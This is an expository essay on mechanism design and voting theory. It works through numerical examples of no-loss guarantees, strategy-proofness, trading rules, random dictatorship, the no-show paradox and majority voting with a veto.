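Suppose a piano is worth anything from £0 to £1,200 to each side, with every value equally likely. If they trade whenever the buyer values it more, the average gain is £200, counting pairs who don't trade. A buyer whose value is £1 higher gets an extra £1 whenever they trade. To keep buyers honest, their expected gain must therefore rise with their value at a rate equal to the chance of a trade, which is *b*/1,200 for a buyer with value *b*. Starting from zero at *b* = 0, this gain adds up to *b*²/2,400, which averages £200 over all buyers. The same calculation gives sellers an average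 of £200. The two sides must therefore receive £400 in total from a gain of £200, so an outsider has to add £200. On average, each side still receives the whole surplus, as under a strategy-proof rule.

Without an outsider, an efficient rule could recover the money by charging each side a flat £100. Before learning their values, the buyer and seller would each expect to gain £100 after the fee, so both would sign. After learning them, a buyer who values the piano below about £490 would expect to lose, and so would a seller who values it above about £710. Efficiency, honesty and a balanced budget are therefore compatible here with an ex ante guarantee but not with an interim one.

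Myerson and Satterthwaite also found the best rule that satisfies the interim guarantee without a subsidy. With values spread evenly, trade takes place only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter of the range, here £300. The average gain, counting cases with no trade, is £168.75, or 84 percent of what is possible. The rule prevents the 7 in 16 worthwhile trades with the smallest gains, which would have averaged £143, compared with £400 for all worthwhile trades.

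A simple game studied by Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson achieves this result. The buyer and seller each name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, the buyer offers two thirds of the piano's value to them plus £100, and the seller asks for two thirds of its value to them plus £300. If the piano is worth £540 to the buyer and £300 to the seller, the buyer offers £460 and the seller asks for £500, so they don't trade and miss out on a combined gain of £240.

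| Rule | Average gain from trade | Share of possible gain | Who expects to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient trade with a £200 subsidy | £200 | 100% | the outsider |
| Efficient trade with flat fees | £200 | 100% | buyers below £490, sellers above £710 |
| Naming prices and splitting the difference | £168.75 | 84% | no one |
| Fixed price of £600 | £150 | 75% | no one |

In this example, the fixed price gives up a further 9 percent of the possible gain, but it is strategy-proof, so it keeps people honest even when they don't trust each other to be.

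How much of the possible gain is lost to the guarantee depends on the probabilities of different values. Liu and colleagues prove that the best rule always captures at least half of the possible gain, and barely more than half for some distributions of values. Researchers had previously known only that the worst-case share was between 0.317 and 0.736.

Some cases involve no loss. In an example by Myerson and Satterthwaite, the object is worth either 1 or 4 to the seller and either 0 or 3 to the buyer, all with equal chances. They should trade only when it is worth 3 to the buyer and 1 to the seller, and both would then accept a fixed price of 2. But if every value in between has even a small chance of occurring, no rule can be fully efficient.

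### Why large groups do worse

Private information is not much of a problem in a market with enough buyers and sellers, because no single trader can affect the price very much. When a group makes one decision that affects everyone, the problem gets worse as the group grows, as Rafael Rob showed in 1989 and George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (Kambhampati, 2026) summarizes both results. In Rob's model, a firm wants to build a polluting plant and must compensate residents, each of whom has a veto and privately knows the damage they would suffer. Mailath and Postlewaite considered every rule that meets the guarantee, keeps people honest in the Bayesian sense and balances the budget. Both papers give conditions under which the chance that the project goes ahead tends to zero as the group grows, even if the cost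 per person stays the same.

Suppose a village of 101 people is considering a flood barrier that costs £25 per person. Each villager privately values it at either £0 or £100, with equal probability. The average value is about £50, so the barrier is almost certainly worth building.

Under the guarantee, villagers who value the barrier at £0 can't be made to pay, and those who value it at £100 could pretend to be among them. They will tell the truth only if it costs them no more than £100 times the amount by which their honest report raises the chance of a barrier. A single report has the most influence, on average, when the village decides by majority, where it changes the result only 8 percent of the time. Villagers who value the barrier at £100 will therefore pay at most £8 each, and the village collects at most about £4 per person. Since the barrier costs £25 per person, contributions can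 pay for it at most 16 percent of the time.

| Villagers | Chance that one report decides a majority | Highest possible chance of a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 25% | 49% |
| 101 | 8% | 16% |
| 10,001 | 0.8% | 1.6% |

If everyone in the village valued the barrier at £25 or more, each could pay £25 without loss. The difficulty comes from protecting people who might value it at less than their share of the cost.

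A compulsory tax of £25 would also solve the problem. Before learning their own values, all the villagers would expect to gain £25. But about half of them would then discover that they were £25 worse off, and they might not vote for the tax after that. In this village, a guarantee given after people know their own values prevents nearly all the gains that an ex ante guarantee would allow.

Kambhampati reaches a similar result without assuming that anyone knows the probabilities. In the model, a firm supplies a public good under a rule that must make honesty best for each person whatever others report, and nobody may lose in any final situation. The firm chooses its rule by comparing worst possible profits, then second-worst profits if there is a tie, and so on. Only one rule is best by this comparison. Suppose the good is worth supplying if more than half the people value it highly, and 90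 out of 100 do. The chance that the firm supplies it is then at most 1 in 1,024, and this limit shrinks exponentially as the group grows. The result adds less to the case against the guarantee than the earlier results do, because it assumes an extremely cautious, profit-seeking firm, and a different designer might supply the good more often.

### Starting from a different baseline

In the piano example, the seller starts with the whole piano and the buyer with none of it. In *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) showed that dividing ownership can remove the impossibility. In their model, several partners own an asset together, each privately knows what it is worth to them, and their values are drawn independently from the same distribution. If no partner's share is too large, a bidding game can always give the asset to the partner who values it most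 without anyone expecting to lose.

Suppose two sisters inherit the piano in equal shares. Each submits a sealed bid, and the higher bidder gets the piano and pays her sister half the winning bid. In equilibrium each bids two thirds of what the piano is worth to her, so the piano always goes to the sister who values it more.

A sister who values it at £600 starts with a half share worth £300 and bids £400. Half the time she wins and pays £200, for a net value of £400. The rest of the time she receives £300 on average. She therefore expects £350, a gain of £50, and a sister with any other value expects to gain more. The guarantee is interim, so she can still end up worse off. If she loses to a bid of £420, she gets only £210 for a share worth £300 to her.

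The game works because neither sister knows whether she will buy or sell. A sole owner can only sell, so she always gains from exaggerating the piano's value, but a sister who exaggerates may end up paying too much for it. With these values, efficient division is possible as long as neither sister owns more than about 79 percent. Above that, it requires a subsidy, which grows with the larger share and reaches the £200 of the buyer and seller example when one sister owns the whole piano.

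Segal and Whinston's *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining* gives general conditions under which efficient bargaining is impossible. One condition is that some possible participants would not change the efficient decision by taking part and are also the worst people the others could face. A buyer who values the piano at £0 is an example, because the seller keeps it whether or not that buyer takes part. When the sisters each own half, no such person exists, because the efficient decision always gives the whole piano to one of them.

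Segal and Whinston (2011) offer a more general remedy in *A simple status quo that ensures participation (with application to efficient bargaining)*. Their baseline is a lottery that gives each outcome the same probability as the rule does. If people's types are independent, any participant could recreate this lottery by reporting a type drawn at random. Honesty is at least as good as any lie, so taking part honestly is at least as good as the baseline. When people like the average outcome no more than the lottery, the average can serve as the baseline instead. The sisters' equal shares are an example, since half a piano is the average of a whole piano and none.

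This remedy works only if someone has the power to set the baseline. In the village, the matching baseline is that the barrier will almost certainly be built and everyone will pay £25. A villager who values the barrier at £0 can then end up at −£25 without violating the guarantee, but like the kidnapper under a baseline of rights, she will still resist if she can. Equal ownership of a piano is easier to defend, but even there someone has to divide the ownership before the two parties know which of them will buy and which will sell.

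### Linking many decisions

If the same people face many similar decisions, they can keep one another honest by limiting how often each may claim to care strongly. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein developed this idea in 2007 and proved that if the decisions are independent and everyone knows how often each preference should occur, the results approach efficiency as the number of decisions grows.

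Suppose Rosa proposes 100 drains across Sam's land. Each is worth either 4 or 10 to her and costs him either 3 or 9, with equal chances. A drain is worth digging unless her gain is 4 and his loss is 9. If they decided on each drain separately, an efficient rule that satisfied the interim guarantee would need an average subsidy of 0.75 per drain.

Instead, they decide on all 100 together. Rosa must report a gain of 10 for exactly 50 drains, and Sam must report a loss of 9 for exactly 50. If Rosa reports 10 for a drain, it goes ahead, and if she reports less, it has an even chance. Each can do no better than to use their high reports on the drains that matter most to them. Rosa also pays Sam a flat 487.5 for the whole batch, which doesn't affect what either of them reports. Each then expects to gain about 112.

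The quotas force a few false reports. If Rosa values 55 drains at 10, she has to report 5 of them as 4. The quotas also fail to protect Sam in rare cases. He would expect to lose overall if he found that he would lose 9 from at least 69 of the drains, which happens in about one batch in 10,000. Both problems matter less in larger batches.

The method requires Sam to accept the whole batch. If people in a long-running partnership can leave whenever they would do better outside it, they may never get close to efficiency, however patient they are. Linking also can't help with a decision that happens only once, such as what A and B do with the universe. But where linking works, people may not need money. If half of the drains crossed Rosa's land and benefited Sam, they could drop the flat payment, and each would still expect to gain about 112.

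## Rules that work without payments

Rosa could pay Sam to accept a drain because he had a use for her money. Many decisions don't allow such a deal. Most countries ban the sale of kidneys, friends choosing a holiday rarely pay one another to give way, and neither A nor B has anything that the other wants. Without payments, the no-loss guarantee is easiest to keep when everyone starts with something of their own and the group only has to decide who swaps with whom.

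### Swapping what people already have

Suppose Rosa, Sam, Tom and Vera each rent an allotment from a council that lets tenants swap plots but not sell them. The baseline is that they all keep their own plots. Swaps can be found with a method called top trading cycles, which the survey *Matching, Allocation, and Exchange of Discrete Resources* credits to the mathematician David Gale. Each tenant points to the owner of the plot they like best, who may be themselves. If you go from each person to the one they point to, you eventually return to someone you have already visited, so there is always at least one cycle. The people in a cycle take the plots they are pointing to and leave. The others then point again, choosing from the remaining plots, and this repeats until nobody is left.

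| | Ranking of plots, best first | Round 1: points to | Round 2: points to | Gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | Sam's, Vera's, her own, Tom's | Sam | Vera | Vera's |
| Sam | Tom's, Rosa's, his own, Vera's | Tom | n/a | Tom's |
| Tom | Sam's, Rosa's, his own, Vera's | Sam | n/a | Sam's |
| Vera | Sam's, Tom's, Rosa's, her own | Sam | Rosa | Rosa's |

Sam and Tom point to each other in the first round, so they swap and leave. Rosa and Vera both wanted Sam's plot, but each prefers the other's to her own, so they swap in the second round.

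Nobody can end up with a plot they like less than the one they brought. Your own plot stays available until you leave, so you would point to yourself before pointing to the owner of a worse plot. The guarantee therefore holds ex post, and nobody needs to know utilities or probabilities to check it.

Lying doesn't help either. To get Sam's plot, Rosa would have to be in a cycle with him, but he and Tom point to each other whatever she reports. She also doesn't need to claim a plot early, because anyone whose arrow leads to her, directly or through others, keeps pointing the same way until she leaves. Any plot she could have had in an earlier round is still available when her turn comes. Alvin Roth proved in 1982 that the method is strategy-proof. In 1994 Jinpeng Ma proved that, if nobody is indifferent between plots, no other rule satisfies the guarantee and is both strategy-proof and Pareto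 efficient.

No group has a reason to break away and trade among themselves, because doing so could not make one member better off without making another worse off. The allocations with this property make up the core. Roth and Postlewaite, in *Weak Versus Strong Domination in a Market with Indivisible Goods*, show that when no one is indifferent between any two goods, the core contains exactly one allocation, which is also the one a market would reach. Suppose Sam's and Tom's plots cost two tokens each and the other two cost one each. If all four people sell their own plot and buy the best one they can afford, they end up with the plots in the table.

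All this depends on each person bringing one plot and wanting one plot. *Stable allocations in discrete economies* (2022) notes that top trading cycles does not extend straightforwardly beyond that case. It proves that when people own and want several objects, there is still an allocation that no group could leave and make all its members better off. The proof assumes that each person sorts objects into acceptable and unacceptable and wants as many acceptable ones as possible.

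### Goods that people can divide

For goods that people can trade in any quantity, however, the economist Leonid Hurwicz proved in 1972 that no strategy-proof rule always produces an efficient result that leaves nobody worse off than before the exchange. *Info in networked world* (Schwartz, 2016) lists the conditions for this result, which are that the goods are divisible, people have well-behaved preferences, and each person cares only about their own share.

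Suppose Rosa has 12 kilos of apples and Sam has 12 kilos of pears. Rosa values a kilo of pears at 2 and a kilo of apples at 1, and Sam values them the other way round. A full swap would raise the value of what each of them has from 12 to 24.

But Rosa can say that a kilo of pears is worth only 0.6 to her. She still seems to value pears more, relative to apples, than Sam does, so an efficient rule can't leave her with apples while he has pears. By her report, all 12 kilos of pears are worth only 7.2, less than the 12 she started with. The rule therefore has to give her all the pears and let her keep at least 4.8 kilos of apples, which together are worth at least 28.8 by her true values.

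A strategy-proof rule must give her at least as much when she is honest as she would get by lying. Sam can tell the same lie about apples, so the rule must also give him at least 28.8. Together they would need 57.6, but the fruit is worth at most 48 to them. If each had a single sealed crate, the only possible trade would be a full swap, and neither could lie to get a better exchange rate.

### One outcome for everyone

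Vera doesn't care who ends up with Tom's plot, but a public decision gives everyone the same outcome. This makes honesty even harder to combine with the guarantee. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently studied voting rules that let people rank three or more options in any order and can select any of those options. They proved that a rule of this kind that doesn't use chance is strategy-proof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one fixed person's favourite always wins.

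A dictatorship can't satisfy the no-loss guarantee, because the dictator may like something that is worse than the baseline for everyone else. So a strategy-proof rule that protects everyone without using chance can have at most two possible results. One must be the baseline, since someone may like it best. The other is a single alternative, fixed before anyone reports, which goes ahead only if nobody prefers the baseline. For Rosa, Sam and Tom, the designer could propose the shared reform, but would have to choose it without using anything they said about the other three options.

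Allowing lotteries makes more strategy-proof rules possible. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) considered rules that turn people's rankings into probabilities for the options. He showed that every strategy-proof rule of this kind is a random mixture of rules in which only one person's ranking counts and rules that allow only two final options. If the rule also never selects an option when there is another that everyone prefers, it must be a random dictatorship, which draws one person by lot and adopts that person's favourite.

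Random dictatorship is strategy-proof because your report matters only if you are drawn as dictator. You then get whatever you named, so you do best by naming your favourite. The fair coin toss between paperclips and staples is an example, with A and B as the possible dictators.

With *n* people and equal chances, the worst that can happen to you is that everyone else names the option you like least. Your expected utility is therefore at least

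(1/*n*) · (your best option) + (1 − 1/*n*) · (your worst option).

On a scale from 0 to 1, that is 1/2 for two people and 1/10 for ten. The chances needn't be equal, so the draw can favour A if A would be more likely to win a fight.

Random dictatorship can protect A and B because their baseline is a lottery over extremes, but it fails when the baseline is a decent compromise. Suppose Rosa wants a holiday by the sea, Sam wants one in the mountains, and they usually go to a lake. Each values their favourite at 1, the lake at 0.8 and the other's favourite at 0. Random dictatorship never selects the lake, so each expects 0.5 instead of 0.8. Asking how strongly people feel doesn't help, because Aanund Hylland showed that the result about random dictatorship still holds for rules that use this information.

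Börgers and Smith (2014), in *Robust mechanism design and dominant strategy voting rules*, show that a designer can make everyone better off than under random dictatorship by letting people's best votes depend on what they believe about one another. Rosa and Sam could, for instance, choose the lake if they both vote for it and draw lots otherwise. Rosa's best vote would then depend on what she expects Sam to do, but neither could get less than 0.5 in expectation by agreeing to the compromise.

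Ties cause another difficulty. If the person whose name comes up likes several options equally, the others can choose among those in random order, as the students did with their rooms. This rule, called random serial dictatorship, is still strategy-proof, but it sometimes produces a lottery that everyone would exchange for another. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no way of handling ties avoids this problem while satisfying even a much weaker form of strategy-proofness.

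### What one person can secure against all the others

Random dictatorship guarantees each person a minimum, but other rules may guarantee more. In *On guarantees, vetoes, and random dictators*, Bogomolnaia, Holzman and Moulin study how much a rule can guarantee someone who knows nothing about the others and fears they will all be hostile. The minimum is a lottery over positions in that person's ranking, such as a one in three chance of their best option and otherwise their worst. A rule guarantees this minimum if everyone has some way of voting that secures a result at least as good, whatever the others do. The rule satisfies the no-loss guarantee if, for each person, this lottery is at least as good as the baseline.

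Many familiar voting rules don't guarantee a voter anything better than their worst option. Under the Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking, or a rule that picks any option that beats every other by majority, two hostile voters can give a third their worst option by submitting the reverse of that person's ranking.

The simplest guarantee is that no one expects to do worse than under a random draw in which every option is equally likely. Any procedure can meet this guarantee if it ends with a round in which each person may reject the result and demand that draw instead.

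If there are at least as many people as options, no rule that treats all people and all options alike can promise more. Suppose three people rank three options *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, so that each option is one person's favourite and another's last choice. Any lottery gives some option a probability of at most 1/3, so the rule can't promise everyone more than a 1/3 chance of their favourite. It also gives some option a probability of at least 1/3, so the rule can't promise everyone less than a 1/3 chance of their last choice. Bogomolnaia and colleagues therefore recommend their methods for small committees and direct bargaining, where options outnumber people, and not for political elections.

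With three people and six options, vetoes and random dictators both become useful. In one veto method, each person strikes out an option and the group draws at random from the rest. In Rosa's worst case, she strikes out her least favourite and the others strike out her two favourites, which leaves an equal chance of each of the three in between.

Plain random dictatorship could leave Rosa with a 2/3 chance of her worst option, if both of the others name it. An adjusted version keeps that chance to at most 1/3, as long as she names her favourite. If the three people name three different options, they draw one of these at random. If they all name the same option, they adopt it. If only two agree, they draw from the two named options and an arbitrary third.

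The table shows the expected utility that these methods secure for three kinds of people, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Method | Options worth 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 | One option worth 0, the rest 10 | One option worth 10, the rest 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw from all six | 5 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| One veto each, then a draw | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Plain random dictatorship | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Adjusted random dictatorship | 4 | 6.7 | 3.3 |

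Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that none of these guarantees, apart from that of plain random dictatorship, can be improved for some ranks without getting worse for others. They think vetoes suit decisions such as appointing someone for life, when people mostly want to avoid a disaster, and random dictatorship suits the division of time, as when two Roman consuls took turns. Vetoes would be useless for A and B, because A would strike out staples and B would strike out paperclips, leaving a universe that neither wants.

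The adjusted version is no longer strategy-proof. If Rosa and Sam have the same favourite and Tom has another, Sam may do better by falsely naming his second choice as his favourite, because it then replaces the arbitrary option. He would still get at least the promised minimum by naming his true favourite.

### When voting is worse than staying at home

A voting rule satisfies participation if nobody can ever do worse by voting than by abstaining. This is also a no-loss guarantee, but its baseline is unusual because people who abstain are still bound by the result of the vote held without them.

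Some widely used rules fail this test. Suppose 11 villagers choose a library site by instant runoff, which eliminates the site with the fewest first choices and transfers those votes to the voters' next choices.

| Voters | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | harbour | market | station |
| 3 | market | station | harbour |
| 4 | station | market | harbour |

The market has the fewest first choices, so it is eliminated and its three votes go to the station, which beats the harbour 7–4. The harbour voters get their last choice. If two of them had stayed at home, the harbour would have had only two votes and been eliminated first. The market would then have beaten the station 5–4, and the two absent voters would have got their second choice. Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams called this the no-show paradox.

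The market would beat either rival in a two-way vote, with or without the two absent voters. An option that beats every other by majority is called a Condorcet winner, and a Condorcet rule always elects one if it exists. Such a rule would choose the market here and avoid the paradox. But Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that no Condorcet rule satisfies participation when there are at least four options and 25 voters. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, lowered the number of voters to 12 using software that tests logical formulas.

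Their proof starts with ten voters. Two rank the options *abdc*, two *dcab*, three *bdca* and three *cabd*. Exchanging *a* with *d* and *b* with *c* leaves this electorate unchanged, so we can assume that the rule picks *a* or *b*. Two more voters then join, both ranking the options *abcd*. The result must still be *a* or *b*, because otherwise one of them would have done better to stay away.

Suppose the winner is *a*. If two of the *bdca* voters leave, *a* must still win, because it is their last choice and any other result would reward them for leaving. If someone who ranks the options *acdb* then joins, *a* must still win, because it is that person's favourite. But *c* now beats each of the other options 6–5, so a Condorcet rule must elect *c*. A similar sequence of voters joining and leaving rules out *b*.

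The limit of 12 voters is exact for four options, because the software found a Condorcet rule for up to 11 voters under which no one is ever worse off for voting. The rule is a table that lists a winner for each of 1,204,215 patterns of majorities. Better-known Condorcet rules fail with fewer voters. The maximin rule, which chooses the option whose worst head-to-head result is least bad, fails with seven voters however it breaks ties.

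Choosing by lottery doesn't help people who judge lotteries by expected utility. Brandt and colleagues show that the same limits apply to rules that may use chance, if the rule must elect any Condorcet winner with certainty and taking part must never lower a voter's expected utility, whatever utilities fit that voter's ranking.

### Why maximizing the total rewards voters

Rules that maximize the sum of utilities always satisfy participation, as Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer (2015), in *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation*, show with a short argument. Let *q* be what the group would choose without Tom and *p* what it chooses with him, let *T* be his utility and let *O* be the total for the others. With Tom included, *p* has the highest total, so

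*O*(*p*) + *T*(*p*) ≥ *O*(*q*) + *T*(*q*).

Without him, *q* was best, so *O*(*q*) ≥ *O*(*p*). The others therefore can't gain from the change, so the first inequality can hold only if *T*(*p*) ≥ *T*(*q*). The same argument shows that a group of people can't lose in total by joining together, although a member might.

Brandl and colleagues also apply this to voters who only rank options. For each pair of options, a voter contributes +1 for the one they prefer and −1 for the other, and the group chooses a lottery that no other lottery beats on the total score. This is called a maximal lottery. It elects a Condorcet winner whenever there is one, and no one ever has a reason to abstain.

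This avoids the no-show paradox only by assuming that a voter prefers whichever of two lotteries is more likely to give the better result. If Rosa values three options at 10, 9 and 0, she would then choose a 0.6 chance of the best and a 0.4 chance of the worst over getting the middle one for certain, even though that lowers her expected utility from 9 to 6. People who judge lotteries this way may still want to lie about their preferences. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong, 2022) proves that with four or more options, no rule that always elects a Condorcet winner can prevent this.

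Random serial dictatorship satisfies an even stronger form of participation, in which taking part makes a voter strictly better off unless the result without them was already the best possible for them (Aziz 2016, *Participation Incentives in Randomized Social Choice*). The rule's exact probabilities are very hard to compute in large groups, but Aziz shows that the maximal recursive rule has the same property and is easy to compute.

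None of this keeps people from falling below the baseline. In the earlier example, Rosa, Sam and Tom have five options and a baseline of 10 each. A rule that maximizes the unweighted total selects the lopsided reform (30, 12, 5) whether Tom votes or not. Under random serial dictatorship, Rosa would choose the lopsided reform and Tom would choose the takeover (2, 5, 20). Sam is indifferent between the lopsided reform and the shared reform (13, 12, 11), so he leaves the choice between them to whoever comes next.

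| Rule | Person | Stays away | Takes part | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | Tom | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Random serial dictatorship | Sam | 8.5 | 9.7 | 10 |

Voting raises Sam's expected utility by more than 1, but he would still prefer that nobody used the rule. Tom doesn't benefit from voting here. He would if the lopsided reform left him with −10, because the group would then choose the shared reform if he voted and the lopsided one if he didn't. People in their position have as good a reason to stop the others from adopting the rule as they have to vote once it is in place.

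### Hiding a fear of risk

Bargaining rules can protect people against the baseline, but they depend on reports of how people feel about risk. Suppose Rosa and Sam have £12,000 to divide and get nothing if they don't agree. Rosa doesn't mind risk, so her utility is the amount she receives, in thousands. Sam does, and his utility is the square root of his amount. The Nash solution gives Sam the amount *s* that maximizes the product of their gains,

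(12 − *s*) · √*s*.

The product of their utilities is highest when Sam gets £4,000 and Rosa gets £8,000. At an even split, adding 1 percent to Rosa's share would raise her utility by 1 percent, while taking the same sum from Sam would lower his by only about half a percent, so moving money from him to her increases the product.

If Sam claims that he doesn't mind risk either, the rule divides the money equally and he gains £2,000. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, showed that when two people divide a single good and can't claim to enjoy risk, each does best by claiming to mind it as little as possible, whatever the other reports. If both can claim not to mind risk at all, they split the good equally, regardless of their true attitudes. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, analysed the corresponding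 game for several goods, where people can also lie about which goods they want, as Rosa did with the pears.

Sam's lie costs Rosa £2,000, but it can't push her below the baseline, because the rule checks her gain against her own report. Sam himself can end up below the baseline, because the rule relies on his false report. Suppose the baseline gave him £4,000 for certain, and the rule could replace it with a coin toss that pays him £12,000 or nothing. The toss is worth 6 to him and the baseline 4 according to his false report, so the rule may choose the toss. The toss is worth only about 1.7 under his true utility, while the baseline is worth 2.

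## Giving people a veto or a vote on the rule

Sam lost in the last example because the bargaining rule relied on what he said about his attitude to risk. A veto protects people more directly. If Tom can keep the baseline by refusing, he never has to accept a change he expects to make him worse off, and nobody needs to know his utilities. A group can give its members a veto over each decision, or over whether to adopt a rule at all.

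### Unanimity when people know their interests

Suppose Rosa, Sam and Tom vote on the earlier reforms one at a time, and a reform replaces the baseline of 10 each only if all three consent. The small reform (12, 11, 10) and the shared reform (13, 12, 11) can pass. Tom vetoes the lopsided reform (30, 12, 5), and Rosa and Sam veto the takeover (2, 5, 20). Only Pareto improvements pass, because anyone who would lose from a reform vetoes it. Wicksell and Buchanan valued unanimity for this property.

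Unanimity doesn't determine which Pareto improvement the group adopts. Rosa could propose the lopsided reform with a payment of 6 to Tom, while Tom could propose it with a payment of 15. Either proposal would leave all three better off than the baseline, and once one has passed, somebody will veto the other. Tom may also refuse Rosa's offer, even though he would gain from it, in the hope of a better one.

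A group can combine payments with a veto if it fixes the payments before anyone votes. Suppose a shared workshop costs 9, split equally, and is worth 8 to Rosa, 4 to Sam and 2 to Tom. Each does best to vote honestly, since a vote affects only whether the workshop goes ahead, not what anyone pays for it. But Tom would have to pay 3, more than the workshop is worth to him, so he vetoes a project worth 5 more to the group than it costs. Shares of 5, 3 and 1 would leave everyone better off, but someone would have to know the three values to set them. The Green-Laffont result implies that no strategy-proof rule can always find such shares without outside money.

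### Why unanimity does badly when people are unsure

Now suppose the three neighbours share a well and are considering switching to a water company, which is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. If they switch, each gains £1,000 if the company is reliable and loses £1,000 if it is not. Each has privately made enquiries, which give the right answer 70 percent of the time, and they vote without telling each other what they found.

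Under unanimity, Rosa's vote matters only if Sam and Tom both vote yes. If they vote according to their enquiries, both must have heard good things. So even if Rosa has heard something bad, the evidence is two to one in favour when her vote matters, and she should vote yes. But if everyone ignored bad news for this reason, a yes vote would no longer be evidence that the company is reliable. In equilibrium, a voter with bad news votes yes about 31 percent of the time. The neighbours then accept a reliable company only 50 percent of the time and an unreliable one 14 percent of the time. They make the right choice in 68 percent of cases, slightly less often than if one of them had decided alone.

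Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer described this problem in 1998 for juries that must be unanimous to convict. A simple majority avoids it here. Everyone votes according to their own findings, and the group is right 78 percent of the time.

But a majority vote doesn't protect someone whose interests differ from the other voters'. Suppose Tom brews beer with the well water and would lose £1,000 even if the company were reliable. If Rosa and Sam have both heard good things, they outvote him. This happens 29 percent of the time, so Tom expects to lose £290.

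### A majority that anyone can veto

In *Get Rid of Unanimity*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2014) study a rule that lets people vote yes, no or veto. A reform passes if a majority votes yes and nobody vetoes it. Under unanimity, a voter can express a doubt only by blocking the reform, whereas this rule lets a voter with a mild doubt vote no and still be outvoted.

Their model has an odd number of voters, at least three, and two equally likely states of the world. Most voters prefer the reform in one state and the status quo in the other, and each has private evidence about which state is the actual one. Each voter has some chance of being a fixed objector, who prefers the status quo in both states.

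Fixed objectors always veto. The other voters know that their votes can matter only if nobody vetoes, so they vote as if there were no fixed objectors. When good and bad news are about equally reliable, as with the water company, these voters vote yes or no according to their evidence.

The table shows a neighbour's expected gain from a vote on the water company, if fixed objectors are rare and neither of the other two is one.

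| Voter | Unanimity | Majority | Majority with veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard something good | £361 | £484 | £484 |
| Heard something bad | £0 | £84 | £84 |
| Loses either way | £0 | −£290 | £0 |

Even a neighbour with bad news gains when majority rule with a veto replaces unanimity, because the company is accepted against her vote only when both of the others have good news. Bouton and colleagues prove more generally that no voter expects to do worse under majority rule with a veto than under unanimity, even after learning their own preferences and evidence, and usually some expect to do better.

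They also compare how often each rule makes the choice that respects every fixed objector and is otherwise right for the actual state. Majority rule with a veto does at least as well as unanimity and simple majority, and strictly better than at least one of them. As the group grows, the veto rule's chance of making that choice approaches certainty. In a group of any size, unanimity can still make mistakes and a simple majority can still overrule objectors.

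Voters who favour good reforms sometimes need the veto too. Suppose a water test finds lead half the time if the supply is unsafe, but only 1 percent of the time if it is safe. One positive test then outweighs two negative ones, so a neighbour whose test is positive should veto. In such cases people vote exactly as they would under a unanimity rule, which also works well.

Some institutions already use similar rules. The 1997 Treaty of Amsterdam let European Union members abstain on foreign policy without blocking a decision, unless more than a third abstained. Bouton and colleagues show that their rule is equivalent to unanimity with abstention if yes votes must outnumber abstentions. They list American juries, NATO and the South American trade bloc Mercosur among bodies that still use unanimity without such a provision.

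The protection is only interim, so voters may still regret the result. The neighbours, for example, accept an unreliable company 22 percent of the time. The rule is also not always the best possible. When bad news is more reliable than good news, but not reliable enough to settle the matter on its own, voters partly disregard their own evidence.

The advantage over unanimity depends partly on voters using the plain no. If nobody does, voters are choosing between yes and a veto, as under unanimity, and the same poor result is an equilibrium. Bouton and colleagues set this equilibrium aside because it is unstable. If a few voters with bad news start voting no, others with bad news will want to do the same. They report strong support for their rule over both alternatives in laboratory experiments.

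The other assumption is that people can't discuss the evidence before voting. Bouton and colleagues note that under both unanimity and their own rule, voters could share everything they know, because fixed objectors keep their veto and have no reason to lie. Three neighbours who talked first would have much less reason to abandon unanimity. Under a simple majority, Tom would have a reason to invent bad news about the company.

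The model also leaves out the size of people's losses. Tom's veto counts the same whether he would lose £1 or £1,000, so one person facing a trivial loss can block a large gain for everyone else. And because the group votes only once on a single proposal, nobody can use a veto to demand a better one.

### A rule that everyone votes to replace

If everyone in a group that uses unanimity would agree to switch to majority rule with a veto, unanimity won't last. Holmstrom and Myerson would say it is not durable. Here is their example of an efficient rule that fails in the same way, retold with Rosa and Sam.

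Rosa and Sam own some land and will build a footpath, a road or a canal on it. Rosa may or may not have goods to ship. A canal may or may not flood Sam's cellar. All four combinations are equally likely, and each person knows only their own situation.

| | Footpath | Road | Canal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa, no goods | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Rosa, goods | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Sam, dry cellar | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sam, flooded cellar | 2 | 1 | −8 |

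They agree on a rule. If Sam says his cellar would flood, they build a road. Otherwise they build a canal if Rosa has goods and a footpath if she doesn't.

Under this rule, each person does best by being honest if the other is honest. The rule is also ex ante incentive efficient, which *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) defines to mean that, before the players know their types, no other rule that keeps people honest is at least as good for both and strictly better for one. However, if Rosa has no goods and Sam's cellar would flood, they build a road, although both would prefer a footpath. If they built a footpath in that case, Sam would claim that his cellar would flood even when it wouldn't, because that claim would ensure that he never ended up with a canal.

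Suppose Rosa learns that she has no goods. Under the rule she expects 1.5, an average of what she would get from the footpath and from the road. She proposes dropping the rule and building a footpath, which would give her 2. Sam agrees, because he likes the footpath best whatever the state of his cellar. So half the time they both vote to abandon a rule that was the best they could do before they knew anything.

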